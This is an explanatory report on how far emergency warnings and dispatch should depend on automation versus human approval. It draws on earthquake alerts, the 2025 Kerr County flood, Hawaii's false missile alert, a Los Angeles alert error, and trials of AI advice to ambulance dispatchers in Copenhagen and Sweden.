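| Gas shut-off for a whole district | 98% | 3.4 times |

The case for automatic action is strong for trains because every second of braking means they are moving more slowly when the shaking arrives. Japan's railways have their own seismometers, some on the coast, which cut power to the line and so apply the brakes. When the magnitude 9 earthquake struck in March 2011, the system began stopping bullet trains in the north-east before the strongest shaking. One test train derailed, but no bullet train carrying passengers did. Automatic braking helps less close to the source. In 2004 an earthquake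 in Niigata derailed a bullet train almost directly above it, though nobody on board died.

A false stop delays passengers and may throw some of them off their feet, but the train can soon move again. Japan's weather agency sends forecasts to railways and other specialist users based on data from a single station, but requires data from at least two before it warns the public. On 1 August 2016, electrical noise at one station, probably from lightning, produced a forecast of a magnitude 9.1 earthquake in Tokyo Bay. The Odakyu railway briefly stopped its trains, but the agency issued no public warning.

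An automatic gas shut-off can wait for strong shaking to be measured on the spot instead of relying on a prediction. Waiting loses very little because the danger comes from pipes that break and leak after the shaking starts. Japanese household gas meters shut off the supply when they detect strong shaking, and a resident can restore it within minutes by pressing a button. A district shut-off is much harder to undo because engineers must inspect the pipes before they turn the gas back on, which took about three months after the 1995 Kobe earthquake. A person, or at least a second local sensor, should therefore confirm a district shut-off, but a single meter can shut off without confirmation.

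### What the formula leaves out

The calculation treats every alert as equal, although alerts vary widely in how many phones they reach and how strong the earthquake is. In 2025, according to Cal OES, an earthquake off Petrolia produced 17 alerts on the MyShake app and 8,400 on Android phones, while one near Julian produced about 693,000 on MyShake and 6.8 million on Android. Most of the 170 alerts concerned earthquakes too weak to hurt many people, so the average benefit depends heavily on rare, large ones. That benefit is also largely unmeasured because it is hard to count the injuries an alert prevented.

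People may also trust later alerts less after a false one, which would reduce B0 for every future earthquake. There is little evidence on this. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) reports that 79% of people who received one of Google's alerts but felt no shaking still found it very helpful. But these people chose to answer a survey, and people may react differently to an alert for an earthquake that never happened than to one for a distant earthquake. Alerts for real earthquakes can also reduce trust. In June 2026, phones in Oakland and Berkeley sounded for a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Mendocino County that many people there hardly felt. ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026) explains that the threshold for an alert is only "weak" shaking.

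The formula's most serious omission is the accuracy of alerts for real earthquakes. It counts an alert that understates a real earthquake as a success, even if the alert fails the people in most danger. Cal OES attributes about 70% of false and missed alerts to earthquakes in the area off Cape Mendocino. ShakeAlert had sent only one alert for an earthquake that never happened, so that figure presumably includes real earthquakes that the system estimated incorrectly.

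### Android's weak warnings in Turkey

Google's Android Earthquake Alerts made this mistake in its deadliest earthquake so far. The system uses phones as seismometers. When a stationary phone detects what may be a P wave, it sends a signal and its rough location to a server, which looks for the same pattern across many phones. In California, Oregon and Washington, Android delivers ShakeAlert's warnings instead.

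On 6 February 2023 a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-eastern Turkey at 4:17 a.m. Android detected it but estimated its magnitude at 4.5 to 4.9, according to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*. About half a million people received a "Be Aware" message, which is meant for light shaking and stays silent on a phone set to Do Not Disturb. Only 469 "Take Action" alerts went out, which sound a loud alarm and could have woken people. Google says ten million people could have received one, with up to 35 seconds of warning. The two large earthquakes that day killed more than 55,000 people.

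A human approver would hardly have helped. Someone looking at an estimate of 4.9 in the first seconds would have had good reason to approve a mild warning, and no reason to suspect that the fault would keep breaking until the earthquake was thousands of times more powerful. Human work was more useful later, when Google's researchers changed the algorithm. In a simulation of the same earthquake, the new version sent ten million Take Action alerts. That result is encouraging, but the researchers already knew how the earthquake had turned out and could have tuned the algorithm to it.

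A magnitude 6.2 earthquake under the Sea of Marmara tested Android's alert system again on 23 April 2025. In *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts*, Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues (2026), nearly all of whom work for Google, report that the system detected the earthquake in 5.3 seconds and alerted more than 16 million users. They calculate that 90% of people in the area with at least weak shaking lived where a correct alert arrived in time, with a median warning of 56 seconds, though only those with a connected Android phone could have received it.

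The strong alerts, labelled Take Action, did much worse than the milder ones. Of roughly eight million people exposed to at least moderate shaking, only about 117,000 were in areas that got a Take Action alert, and it came 7 to 18 seconds after that shaking had begun. Most of the others had already received the milder alert. The Take Action area was too small because the magnitude estimate had stopped rising at 6.04. Among the 67,056 users who answered a survey, about half said the alert came before the shaking, but within 50 km of the epicentre most said it came during or after. At least 359 people were injured in Istanbul, mostly in the panic rather than by falling masonry. Nobody has established whether alerts made the panic better or worse, so the harm a false alert would do is also uncertain.

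In June 2026, two earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 hit Venezuela 39 seconds apart. The Next Web (2026) reports that Google's system treated the overlapping waves as one large event and sent nearly 1.4 million Take Action alerts. That is far more than 469, but without knowing how many people were in danger, we cannot say what share of them got the right warning.

Android has also sent false alerts. After phones in São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro received a false alert at about 2 a.m. for a magnitude 5.5 earthquake, Google switched the system off in Brazil while it investigated, according to The Verge's *Google's Android-based earthquake detector had a false alarm*. Like disconnecting the Nevada stations, this could prevent only later false alerts.

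Such corrections depend on people learning about failures. Google told the BBC in 2023 that its system had "performed well" in Turkey, and its researchers didn't publish what had gone wrong until more than two years later. Harold Tobin, who directs the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network, worried that some countries might decide not to build their own systems because Google already had one. Slashdot's *Google Updates Android Earthquake Alerts With 200+ Regions* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Google began expanding its alerts from 98 to more than 200 regions. Google runs the system, so officials in a country without its own seismic network may have no independent way to check how well it works.

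## Flood warnings and evacuation orders that people must approve

A large river usually rises slowly enough for someone to read the forecast before the public hears about it. Most flood services therefore, unlike ShakeAlert, leave the decision to warn to a person. Software may produce the forecast, but no warning goes out unless that person acts. In Kerr County, Texas, early on 4 July 2025, a firefighter asked for a local alert and a dispatcher replied that a supervisor had to approve it first. The flood killed more than 100 people in the county. Most of the delay that night had causes other than the approval step.

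### From the forecast to the phone

In the United States, the National Weather Service issues a flood watch when flooding is possible and a flash flood warning when it is imminent or under way. A forecaster decides after comparing radar, river gauges and computer models. If the forecaster tags the warning as "considerable" or worse, it also sets off Wireless Emergency Alerts, which sound on enabled phones in the area. County and city officials can send their own alerts. They write a message and mark an area in commercial software, which sends the alert to a federal gateway called IPAWS. The gateway relays it to phone networks and broadcasters.

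AI is most established in forecasting, the first step toward a flood warning or evacuation order. Google's AI model forecasts river floods up to seven days ahead. Nearing and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google, found that on rivers without gauges, its five-day forecasts of extreme floods were about as reliable as a leading conventional system's same-day estimates. Flash floods on small creeks are harder to forecast because a storm that stalls a few miles away floods a different valley.

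AI is also used near the end of the warning process. The National Weather Service uses it to translate warnings into Spanish and several other languages, and some alert vendors offer language models that draft a message for an official to edit. Approval protects people less here than it seems to, because an official who speaks only English can't tell whether the Vietnamese version sends people uphill or down to the river road.

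People still mostly decide when to issue warnings, and there is little evidence on what would happen if AI decided instead. Shams reviewed 27 publications on AI in emergency management for *Can AI Replace Human Stakeholders in Emergency Management?* and found that most were conceptual or relied on simulations. The Kerr County flood shows how the human part of the warning process can fail, but not what would have happened if AI had made the decision.

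### Kerr County, 4 July 2025

The flood killed at least 135 people across central Texas, including 28 at Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp near Hunt. The river levels in the timeline below come from the Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees' *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026), and the times of the phone alerts from The Texas Tribune's *Can sirens help save lives in the next flood?* (2025). The county sent texts and recorded calls through CodeRED, a commercial service.

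| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:18 p.m., 3 July | Forecasters issue a flood watch |
| 1:14 a.m., 4 July | Forecasters issue a flash flood warning that names Hunt; first phone alert |
| 2:52 a.m. | An inn manager makes the first emergency call about the flood |
| About 3:00 a.m. | The river at Hunt stands at about 10 feet and is about to rise steeply |
| 3:35 and 4:03 a.m. | Forecasters send more phone alerts |
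| 4:22 a.m. | A firefighter asks for a CodeRED alert to Hunt |
| 5:10 a.m. | The river at Hunt peaks at 37.5 feet |
| About 5:20 to 5:50 a.m. | The first residents receive the CodeRED alert; accounts differ on the time |

When the firefighter made the request, a road sign on the highway was already under water. The dispatcher answered, "we have to get that approved with our supervisor", according to a recording obtained by KSAT (2025), a San Antonio television station. The Independent reports that the first alerts came about an hour after the request, while ABC News (2025) reports that the first came after 90 minutes and that some messages arrived after 10 a.m. By either account, the alert probably reached nobody in Hunt before the river peaked.

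### How much of the delay was approval

The CodeRED alert went out more than four hours after the forecasters' warning. For the first 188 minutes, there is no record of a request for anyone to approve. The approval rule can explain only the last 60 to 90 minutes of the delay, and probably not all of that. According to Ligon, Sheriff Larry Leitha testified that two dispatchers handled more than 600 calls in the first few hours. The recording shows that the alert needed approval, but not how long the supervisor took or how long the message then waited for someone free to send it.

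Instant approval at 4:22 would have given people in Hunt 48 minutes before the peak and could have saved lives, especially further downstream, where the water arrived later. But some roads out of Hunt were already impassable, because the river there had reached the "major" flood level at about 4 a.m. (The Texas Tribune, *As the floods hit, Kerrville officials’ messages show lack of information*, 2025).

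The longer delay came because no one was in charge. The investigating committees found that the county judge, who heads emergency management, was away, and that the emergency coordinator was ill and asleep with nobody standing in. The sheriff slept until 4:20 a.m., according to KPRC's *Kerr County Sheriff details response timeline for deadly July 4 floods* (2025). State planners had sent alerts and held briefings before the storm, but the committees concluded that county officials "effectively disregarded" them. Texas law lets local officials order an evacuation but doesn't require them to attend the state's briefings.

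The county had a plan that called for "increased readiness" after a flood watch and "high readiness" after a flash flood warning, when suitable actions "may include" notifying the public and evacuating low-lying areas. Forecasters issued that warning at 1:14 a.m., but the plan relied on people to act, and they were asleep. Any arrangement that treats silence as refusal has this weakness.

Other causes had nothing to do with approval. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, in *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026), found that the 1:14 a.m. warning came 106 minutes before the river reached flood stage near Hunt. For Kerrville, 9.5 miles downstream, the effective lead time was 26 minutes, short of the service's goal of 65. Scripps News reports that the weather service had vacancies at the time, but its staff told the investigators that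 these didn't affect the forecasts or alerts. Satija and Grunau (2026) report in *Kerr County has new flood sirens* that there were no working river gauges near Camp Mystic. An automatic siren there would have had no local reading to trigger it.

Warnings that didn't need the county's approval did not always lead people to act either. The weather service's phone alerts needed only a forecaster's decision, and several went out before the firefighter asked for CodeRED. The sheriff's timeline lists the 1:14 a.m. warning as released on CodeRED. *Key differences spared Texas lives in second straight July flood* (Martinez, Foxhall and Ashby, 2026) reports that some people had no signal or had switched alerts off, and that others weren't worried because the area floods often. Camp Mystic banned phones in its cabins, and its written plan was for campers to stay put in a flood. The committees concluded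 that everyone there had time to walk to higher ground between the 1:14 a.m. warning and about 3 a.m.

A second flood struck the region in July 2026, with two confirmed deaths at first count. Martinez and colleagues report that forecasters took the same approach as before, while residents and responders had more tools and were more anxious. The tools alone don't deserve credit for the outcome, because the rain came in several rounds over days instead of one burst at night. Mallonee (2026), in *What another Texas flood revealed about the state's warning system*, describes a man near Comfort who checked the river authority's new website at midnight and went to bed reassured. A neighbour's phone call woke him four hours later, after the river had risen 25 feet upstream.

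### Hawaii's missile warning

Approval takes time, but it is supposed to prevent false alerts. At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, it failed to stop Hawaii's emergency management agency from falsely warning the whole state that a ballistic missile was on its way and that the alert was not a drill.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone and broadcast networks, found that the employee who sent the alert had failed to hear or understand that it was a drill. The recorded message for the drill began and ended with the word "exercise" but also contained the sentence "This is not a drill." When the software asked the employee to confirm the alert, he did, because he believed the missile was real. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error* lists two other causes from the investigation. A misunderstanding between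 the night and day supervisors left the drill without enough supervision, and the employee's agency didn't require a second officer to confirm a missile alert.

A second officer would probably have stopped this one, because others in the room understood that it was a drill. But a second officer wouldn't have helped if everyone had misheard the recording. The second person needs separate information, such as the exercise schedule, just as the two Patriot batteries needed radars that didn't share a fault.

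According to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, the agency posted on social media after 13 minutes that there was no missile, but took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones and broadcasters. The governor was slow to repeat the social media notice because he didn't know his Twitter password, according to WABE's *Worker Who Sent Hawaii False Alert Thought Missile Attack Was Imminent*. Many people who called the emergency number couldn't get through. The agency had never planned for a false alert, so its staff had no correction ready and had to work out how to send one. The FCC concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the delay in correcting it. Preparing a correction in advance is easier to justify than adding safeguards against false alerts, because it wouldn't delay the warning of a real attack.

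### The evacuation warning sent to all of Los Angeles County

In Los Angeles, the people involved did not make that mistake. At 3:56 p.m. on 9 January 2025, during a week of destructive wildfires, the county sent an evacuation warning meant for the area near the Kenneth Fire. Phones across the county, which has about 10 million people, received it.

Los Angeles County (2025) described the chain of approval in a letter to Congress. Commanders at the fire decide which zones are in danger. A county representative at the command post relays the request to the emergency operations centre, where an alert team selects the zones in software made by Genasys and sends the message. According to Insurance Journal (2025), a congressional report found that staff had marked the correct area but IPAWS never received the location data. Genasys suspected a network disruption. The county wrote that the company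 had traced the fault to version 2 of the software's user interface but couldn't reproduce it.

Everyone in the chain had therefore approved a correct warning. The staff saw nothing unusual on the screen while preparing it and learned of the error only after phones had sounded. They cancelled the alert and sent a correction. Some phones kept receiving old alerts for days, probably because masts that had lost power sent stored messages when they came back on. The county did not control the masts.

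Genasys has since added a message that tells the user when an alert is about to go to the whole county. The message will help if the software checks the data it actually sends, but if it checks only the zones the user selected, it could miss the same fault, because the user had selected the correct zones that time.

The county was also criticized for warning people too late in the Eaton Fire, which broke out two days before the false alert, according to Government Technology's *Congress Members Probing L.A. County’s Faulty Emergency Alert System*. Requiring human approval therefore prevented neither late warnings nor false alerts in Los Angeles. Removing people doesn't prevent false alerts either, since an automatic system sent one for a non-existent earthquake in Nevada. There are too few cases to tell whether human-approved or automatic warnings are more often false.

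### Deciding before the river rises

People can also make the decision weeks or months ahead and let a forecast trigger it. Aid agencies, which call this anticipatory action, agree in advance on a forecast, a threshold, a sum of money and what it will be spent on, so that nobody has to negotiate while the water is rising.

One of the best-studied examples is a United Nations scheme for floods on the Jamuna river in Bangladesh. Agencies start to prepare when a global forecast gives more than a 50% chance, about ten days ahead, of a flow so high that it occurs about once in five years. They act when Bangladesh's flood centre forecasts, about five days ahead, that the river will rise at least 0.85 metres above the official danger level at one gauging station. In July 2020 the forecasts met both conditions, and the UN's emergency fund released about $5.2 million. The World Food Programme sent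 roughly $53 each to more than 23,000 households, most of it before the flood peaked.

Pople, Hill and colleagues (2021) compared households that got the money with similar ones that didn't. Recipients were 36% less likely to go a whole day without eating during the flood, and three months later they were still eating better. The payments weren't randomised, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The study also compared early cash only with no cash, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from acting on a preset trigger instead of waiting for an official to decide.

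If agencies set a strict threshold at the point where the expected benefits and harms of acting are equal, acting and waiting are worth almost the same just below it. Waiting at 49% when the threshold is 50% therefore loses little on average, even though the cutoff looks arbitrary. Arguing about whether 49% is close enough could do more harm, because it uses up lead time.

People can still use judgement in such a scheme. The first trigger lets staff check phone numbers and move supplies without committing the main sum, and if the forecast falls just short of the second, the fund can make an ordinary emergency grant. There is a stronger reason to depart from the rule when people know something the forecast leaves out, such as a breached embankment or a flood in another basin. A trigger based on the Jamuna could not have detected the severe floods that hit Sylhet, in north-eastern Bangladesh,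 in 2022.

Texas is now writing similar rules for sirens. The Texas Water Development Board's *Flash Flood Warning Siren Guide* (2026) requires communities in the flood-prone areas it designates to name at least one river gauge as a trigger, set a threshold and state who may authorise the siren. Each community can decide whether the siren sounds automatically. The guide notes that automation helps most outside working hours and on holidays but may cause more false alarms. It recommends using two triggers to activate the siren, unless lives are in immediate danger or somebody has seen the flood.

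The guide's sample policy also adjusts the level of human control based on past false alarms. After three within 12 months, the community suspends automatic activation and requires two manual checks. This is a sensible response to evidence, but the policy has no matching rule to loosen control after a siren sounds too late.

Kerr County had still not settled the question on the eve of the flood's first anniversary. Satija and Grunau found half a dozen new sirens along the river, but the rules for using them were a "work in progress". The county's new emergency coordinator said he would decide when to sound them from weather reports and gauge readings. Stuart Gross, a code enforcement officer in the nearby city of Ingram, wanted them automated. If somebody has to push the button, he said, "I don't think it's any good." The events of 2025 support his view, but only nine gauges measured the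 Guadalupe across the county, with one on each of the two forks where floods start. With automated sirens, one faulty gauge could set off a siren when there was no flood, and a flood between gauges might not set one off in time.

### Why an evacuation order is different

An unnecessary evacuation is harder to undo than a false earthquake alert. A person who takes cover under a table can get up a minute later, but an evacuation closes businesses, fills roads and shelters, and separates patients from their usual care. Even if officials cancel the order, they can't quickly return a hospital's patients to their beds.

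Evacuating can also kill people who would have survived at home. When Hurricane Rita approached Texas in 2005, roughly 100 people died in the evacuation, including 23 nursing-home residents whose bus caught fire. Nomura and colleagues (2013) found that after nursing homes evacuated because of the Fukushima nuclear accident, their residents died at about 2.7 times the earlier rate. The rate varied widely between homes, which suggests that careful preparation can reduce the danger.

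In a flash flood, the route and timing of an evacuation matter as much as the decision to go. During a 1987 flood on the Guadalupe, rising water overtook a camp bus, and ten campers drowned after leaving it to wade to dry ground. At Camp Mystic in 2025, the director apparently loaded the girls from one cabin into his vehicle, and the river swept it away. The 1:14 a.m. warning had included a reminder that most flood deaths occur in vehicles. An evacuation order that arrives late and doesn't include directions for leaving could send people onto a flooded road.

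Given these downsides, the expected-value test used for earthquake alerts favours a human check whenever a forecast leaves hours to make one. An official can ask whether the bridge is still open, which care homes need ambulances and whether the shelter has power. But a message to walk to higher ground causes little disruption, and people can walk back. In places like Hunt, a river gauge could reasonably trigger that message without approval if a second gauge or a rainfall reading supports it. For a wider evacuation, the county needs someone awake with the authority to order it, and a deputy who takes over if that person doesn't answer the phone.

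## Emergency calls: two trials of AI advice to dispatchers

An emergency dispatcher must judge over the phone how ill a patient is and how soon to send an ambulance. A city's dispatchers make this judgement hundreds of times a day, often enough for researchers to run randomised trials, whereas a county may order an evacuation once in a decade. In *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) searched six databases for work published from 2021 to August 2026 and found 18 studies, two of them randomised trials. One tested alerts for cardiac arrest in Copenhagen, and the other tested a risk score for waiting patients in Sweden.

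These trials are the most direct evidence from emergency work on how people respond to AI advice. In both, a person made the final decision, with or without that advice. The trials therefore measured the effect of adding the advice, and can only be used to estimate what would have happened if the AI had decided.

### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

Someone who phones because her husband has collapsed may not realise that his heart has stopped. If the dispatcher recognises this, the dispatcher can talk her through chest compressions while the ambulance is on its way. Dispatchers miss up to a quarter of cardiac arrests outside hospital during the first call, according to Puticiu, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*.

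Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested a program that monitored Copenhagen's emergency calls and estimated, second by second, how likely a cardiac arrest was. When the estimate passed a threshold, the system randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or suppressed it. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, could ignore an alert. If they accepted it, they had instructions to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor at once.

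Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) with alerts and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without them, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.15). The alerts did not make dispatchers faster either. Both groups took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest, although the program had identified it after about 1.4 minutes. Puticiu and colleagues write that the trial "further validated" real-time support, which is a fair comment on the program's accuracy but not on whether it helped dispatchers.

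The program did find more arrests than dispatchers when Blomberg and colleagues compared the two over all 169,049 calls it had processed.

| | Dispatchers | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cardiac arrests recognised (sensitivity) | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Share of other calls correctly left alone (specificity) | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Share of suspected arrests that were real (positive predictive value) | 55.8% | 17.8% |

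The program looks much worse in the last row than in the second because cardiac arrests are rare. Between six and seven of every 1,000 calls involved one. The program flagged five or six of those, along with about 26 calls that didn't involve a cardiac arrest. A dispatcher who saw an alert therefore had good reason to think it was probably wrong.

If dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more full responses, or about 28 for each extra arrest. That would have raised the number of ambulances travelling with lights and sirens by 2.7%, roughly three more a day. A city with spare ambulances might well accept this, but where patients are already queuing, some of the extra ambulances would be taken from other people who needed them. The trial measured recognition rather than survival, so its results don't show how many of the 54 patients would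 have lived.

A service could require less than a full response to an alert. For instance, the dispatcher could ask again whether the patient is breathing normally, which takes a few seconds and doesn't involve sending anyone. The trial did not test this.

### What the Copenhagen analysis left out

The main comparison covers only confirmed arrests that the program had flagged. The researchers randomised 5,242 calls and then excluded 4,588 of them, mostly because the alert was false. These exclusions were planned and make sense for measuring recognition, which requires a real arrest. But the comparison therefore does not measure how false alerts affected dispatchers, who may have sent ambulances needlessly or learned to pay less attention to the screen.

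It also leaves out the 15% of arrests that the program missed. Radiologists found fewer cancers when the AI had failed to mark them, and dispatchers might likewise be slower to suspect an arrest when no alert appears. The trial could not test for this because the program produced no alert to show or suppress in those calls.

The selection also made a large benefit impossible to find. Blomberg and colleagues planned the trial to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, but in the calls they analysed, dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests. Even perfect recognition would have been an improvement of only 9.5 points. A rough confidence interval from the published counts runs from about two points worse to seven points better, so the alerts may still have a useful effect, though the trial rules out a dramatic one.

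Dispatchers failed to recognise 54 arrests, 32 of them in the group that saw no alert. An alert was on the screen in only 22. In *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, Hildt (2025) notes that no study has investigated why dispatchers made so little use of the alerts. She suggests several possible reasons, including poor training, lack of trust, the absence of any explanation on the screen and the number of false alerts. Blomberg and colleagues concede that they should have trained the dispatchers more.

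The program also had no information that the dispatcher lacked, since both were listening to the same caller. Lee and colleagues describe a later analysis which found that the program tended to miss arrests when callers gave misleading symptoms, said that the patient was breathing normally or struggled with the language. Those calls are hard for people as well, and Hildt reports that the program missed the same patients as the dispatchers, though fewer of them. The program could not correct a caller's mistake, whereas a video link or a neighbour at the scene might.

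The servers were also too small and failed to process about a quarter of the calls during the trial. Any service that let such a program decide alone would still need dispatchers who could recognise a cardiac arrest without it.

### One ambulance and several patients in Sweden

Uppsala and Västmanland, two regions of central Sweden, have about half a million people and at most 32 ambulances between them. When an ambulance becomes free and several patients are waiting, somebody has to decide who gets it. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, tested whether a risk score improves that choice.

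In these regions nurses take the calls and record the answers in a structured form. The model calculates a score from those answers, the nurses' notes, the patient's age and sex, and the time and place of the call. When an ambulance became free, the dispatcher selected the waiting patients on the screen and pressed a button. In about half the cases, chosen at random, the screen then marked the patient with the highest score, in red if the model's confidence was high and in orange if it wasn't. In the other half it showed no score. Either way, the dispatcher talked to the nurses who had taken the calls and then chose a patient.

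The researchers judged the choices by the first vital signs the ambulance crews measured, such as pulse, temperature and level of consciousness. A standard scale, the National Early Warning Score, combines these into one number that is higher for sicker patients. A choice counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest score, or to one who tied for it. The trial included 1,245 situations and 2,764 patients.

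| Who chose | Sicker patient went first | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random choice) | 55.7% | Simulation |
| Staff without the score | 62.5% | Trial |
| Staff with the score | 68.3% | Trial |
| Model when confident, staff otherwise | 71.8% | Estimate made afterwards |
| Model always | 72.2% | Estimate made afterwards |

Without the score, trained nurses and dispatchers did only about seven percentage points better than chance, which shows how hard it is to rank patients by phone. With the score, that advantage nearly doubled, which meant one more correct choice in about every 17 situations. Staff also decided faster. The median time from pressing the button to sending the ambulance fell from 202 seconds to 96, although the researchers had not planned to measure this.

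### How firm the Swedish result is

The gain of 5.8 points is only just statistically significant (p = 0.047), and the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.00, which would mean no effect, to 1.63. The researchers filled in missing vital signs with a statistical method that uses random numbers. They report that a different starting point for those numbers can move the result to either side of the usual significance threshold, and they ask readers not to treat the result as a simple yes or no.

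The researchers had planned for 1,500 situations but stopped early because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis. That reason is less worrying than stopping because the results look good, but it left the trial with less statistical power than it needed.

Some dispatchers may also have tried to get around the randomisation by repeating a comparison when no score appeared, in the hope of getting one. The researchers discarded 350 comparisons, nearly all because the dispatcher had compared the same patients again before sending anyone an ambulance. Of these, 200 had started in the group without the score, more than chance would explain. The patients in the two groups were still similar, and Spangler and colleagues think bias is unlikely. Lee and colleagues, however, rate the trial at high risk of bias, compared with "some concerns" for the Copenhagen trial.

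Staff also did better with the score on a second measure, which combines what the ambulance crew found and did, whether the patient went to hospital with lights and sirens, and whether the patient was admitted or died. They sent the first ambulance to the patient who ranked highest on this measure in 69.6% of cases with the score and 63.0% without (p = 0.041). But the model was trained to predict these same outcomes, so this result isn't independent support. The average gap in vital signs between the patient who went first and those who waited was also larger with the score, but not significantly.

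The results suggest that the score probably helps a little, though a repeat of the trial could easily find no benefit. They apply only to adults whom a nurse had already judged not to need an ambulance with lights and sirens. Nobody has tested the score on the most urgent patients, for whom a wrong choice would do the most harm.

### What the overrides cost

When the screen showed a score, staff sent the first ambulance to the patient it favoured in 80.9% of cases and overrode it in the other 19.1%, about 126 situations. They chose the favoured patient in 54.0% of cases when the score was hidden, so the advice changed what they did.

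Those overrides made the choices worse by the trial's own measure. If staff had always followed the score, the sicker patient would have gone first in an estimated 72.2% of situations instead of 68.3%, or about 26 more. If all 26 came from the 126 overrides, the model's choice would have been right about 20 percentage points more often in those situations than the staff's. Some overrides must have been correct, but staff could not judge well enough when to override.

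Dispatchers followed the model's choice almost equally often whether the colour of the mark showed that it was confident (81.7%) or not (80.3%), although the choice was right in 78.5% of the confident cases and 67.4% of the others. Showing people a model's confidence does not guarantee that they will use the information. The physicians whom a traffic light helped to question a chatbot's errors had been trained on AI and could study a written case at leisure, while these dispatchers had a queue of patients.

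The estimate for a mixed arrangement is the most useful figure for deciding how much control to keep. If the model had decided only the cases in which it was confident, and staff had decided the rest, the result would have been 71.8%. This would have kept nearly all of the benefit of following the model in every case, because staff chose about as well as the model when it was unsure.

However, the researchers calculated this after the trial, from decisions made under a different arrangement. Staff could see the score when they made the uncertain choices, and they were still responsible for every decision. If a machine took over the confident cases, staff would get less practice and might pay less attention to the rest. Before anyone could rely on the 71.8%, a trial would have to assign some situations to the mixed arrangement and others to staff with advice.

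### Whether dispatchers know better

Dispatchers could object that the measure is unfair because they consider factors that vital signs omit. For example, an elderly man with a broken hip may be lying on a cold floor in severe pain with a normal pulse and temperature. Sending him the first ambulance would be defensible, but it would count as an error in the trial if the other patient had a fever.

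The trial's design partly addresses this. Before pressing the button, dispatchers had to exclude situations where the patients' locations affected the choice or something at the scene raised or lowered the risk. The protocol's examples were a patient outdoors in danger of hypothermia and a patient already with health care staff. Dispatchers also excluded calls received more than 30 minutes apart. The best-known reasons for overriding a medical score should therefore have been absent, and the remaining overrides were mostly disagreements about who was sicker.

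The measure still left out pain and distress, and Spangler and colleagues accept that vital signs may not perfectly match a patient's need for an ambulance. They point to the similar result on the second measure, which includes treatment by the crew and admission to hospital. This is somewhat reassuring, but the model had learned to predict those outcomes, so a dispatcher with a different and perhaps better idea of need would score worse on both measures.

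The exclusions also limit what a service could hand over to the model, because the 72.2% covers only cases that a person had already judged suitable for a purely medical comparison. Without that step, the model could send the only free ambulance to a slightly sicker patient 40 kilometres away while someone else waited around the corner. Even if the model made the final choice, a dispatcher would first have to decide whether the case was suitable for it, or the service would at least need a reliable rule about distance and conditions at the scene. The trial suggests that people may add more through this earlier form of control than by second-guessing the model's score.

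The tasks in the two trials differed too much to show that Swedish staff trusted AI and Danish staff didn't. In Sweden, the dispatcher asked for the advice when choosing between patients, and following it required no extra ambulance because one of the patients was going to get the ambulance anyway. In Copenhagen, the alert appeared in the middle of a conversation without being requested, was wrong more than four times in five, and called for an additional ambulance and a doctor.

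### Newer models without trials

The other 16 studies that Lee and colleagues found are weaker. Eleven developed a model on past calls, and none of those tested it on data from an independent service or checked whether its estimated risks matched real frequencies. A model can also be more accurate overall but underestimate urgency more often, which is the error that leaves seriously ill patients waiting. In one of the eleven, by Wang and colleagues, a model classified urgency correctly in 60.8% of cases, compared with 47.6% for call-centre specialists, but underestimated it in 8.1% of cases, compared with 6.7% for the specialists.

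Language models have been used in this field only in simulations. In a study by Shekhar and colleagues, GPT-4o Mini agreed with paramedics about which request should get an ambulance first in 76.5% of written scenarios. Agreement rose to 93.8% when the paramedics were unanimous, but these were the easy cases, where a dispatcher needs the least help. Much stronger models are now available, so these figures are a poor guide to what current AI could do. In Norway, *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a model for recognising strokes, but this study was also exploratory and used past calls. Lee and colleagues excluded preprints and conference papers, so they could have missed a recent trial.

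### Seattle's prompts to send less help

Emergency services are already using AI on calls without waiting for more trials. Since December 2023, a system from the Danish company Corti has analyzed every medical call to Seattle's fire department. When it classifies a caller as suitable for a nurse line instead of an immediate ambulance, a message appears on the dispatcher's screen. The Seattle Times revealed the practice in June (Beekman, 2026, *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*). The department's medical director, Michael Sayre, is a co-author of the Copenhagen trial.

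The dispatcher decides, and the department told Beekman that it doesn't penalise those who ignore a prompt. Formally, this is the same level of control as in Copenhagen, but following a mistaken prompt in Seattle delays an ambulance for someone who needs it, whereas a mistaken alert in Copenhagen could at worst send an unnecessary one. The city's ambulance contractor runs the nurse line, where the usual limits on ambulance response times don't apply. Pamela Hogan's case shows what a wrong transfer can lead to. In 2022, a year before the prompts began, she waited more than ten hours for an ambulance after being transferred to the nurse line and was later found dead at home.

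The prompts changed behaviour more than the Copenhagen alerts did. The fire department says transfers to the nurse line rose by 32%, correcting an earlier claim of 50% in a Corti press release. Sayre had hoped that dispatchers would become more consistent with one another, but he said in 2025 that they had not. It is unknown whether the additional callers were suitable for the nurse line. The department has no figures on how the AI affects patients, and the city wasn't tracking how long transferred callers waited for an ambulance.

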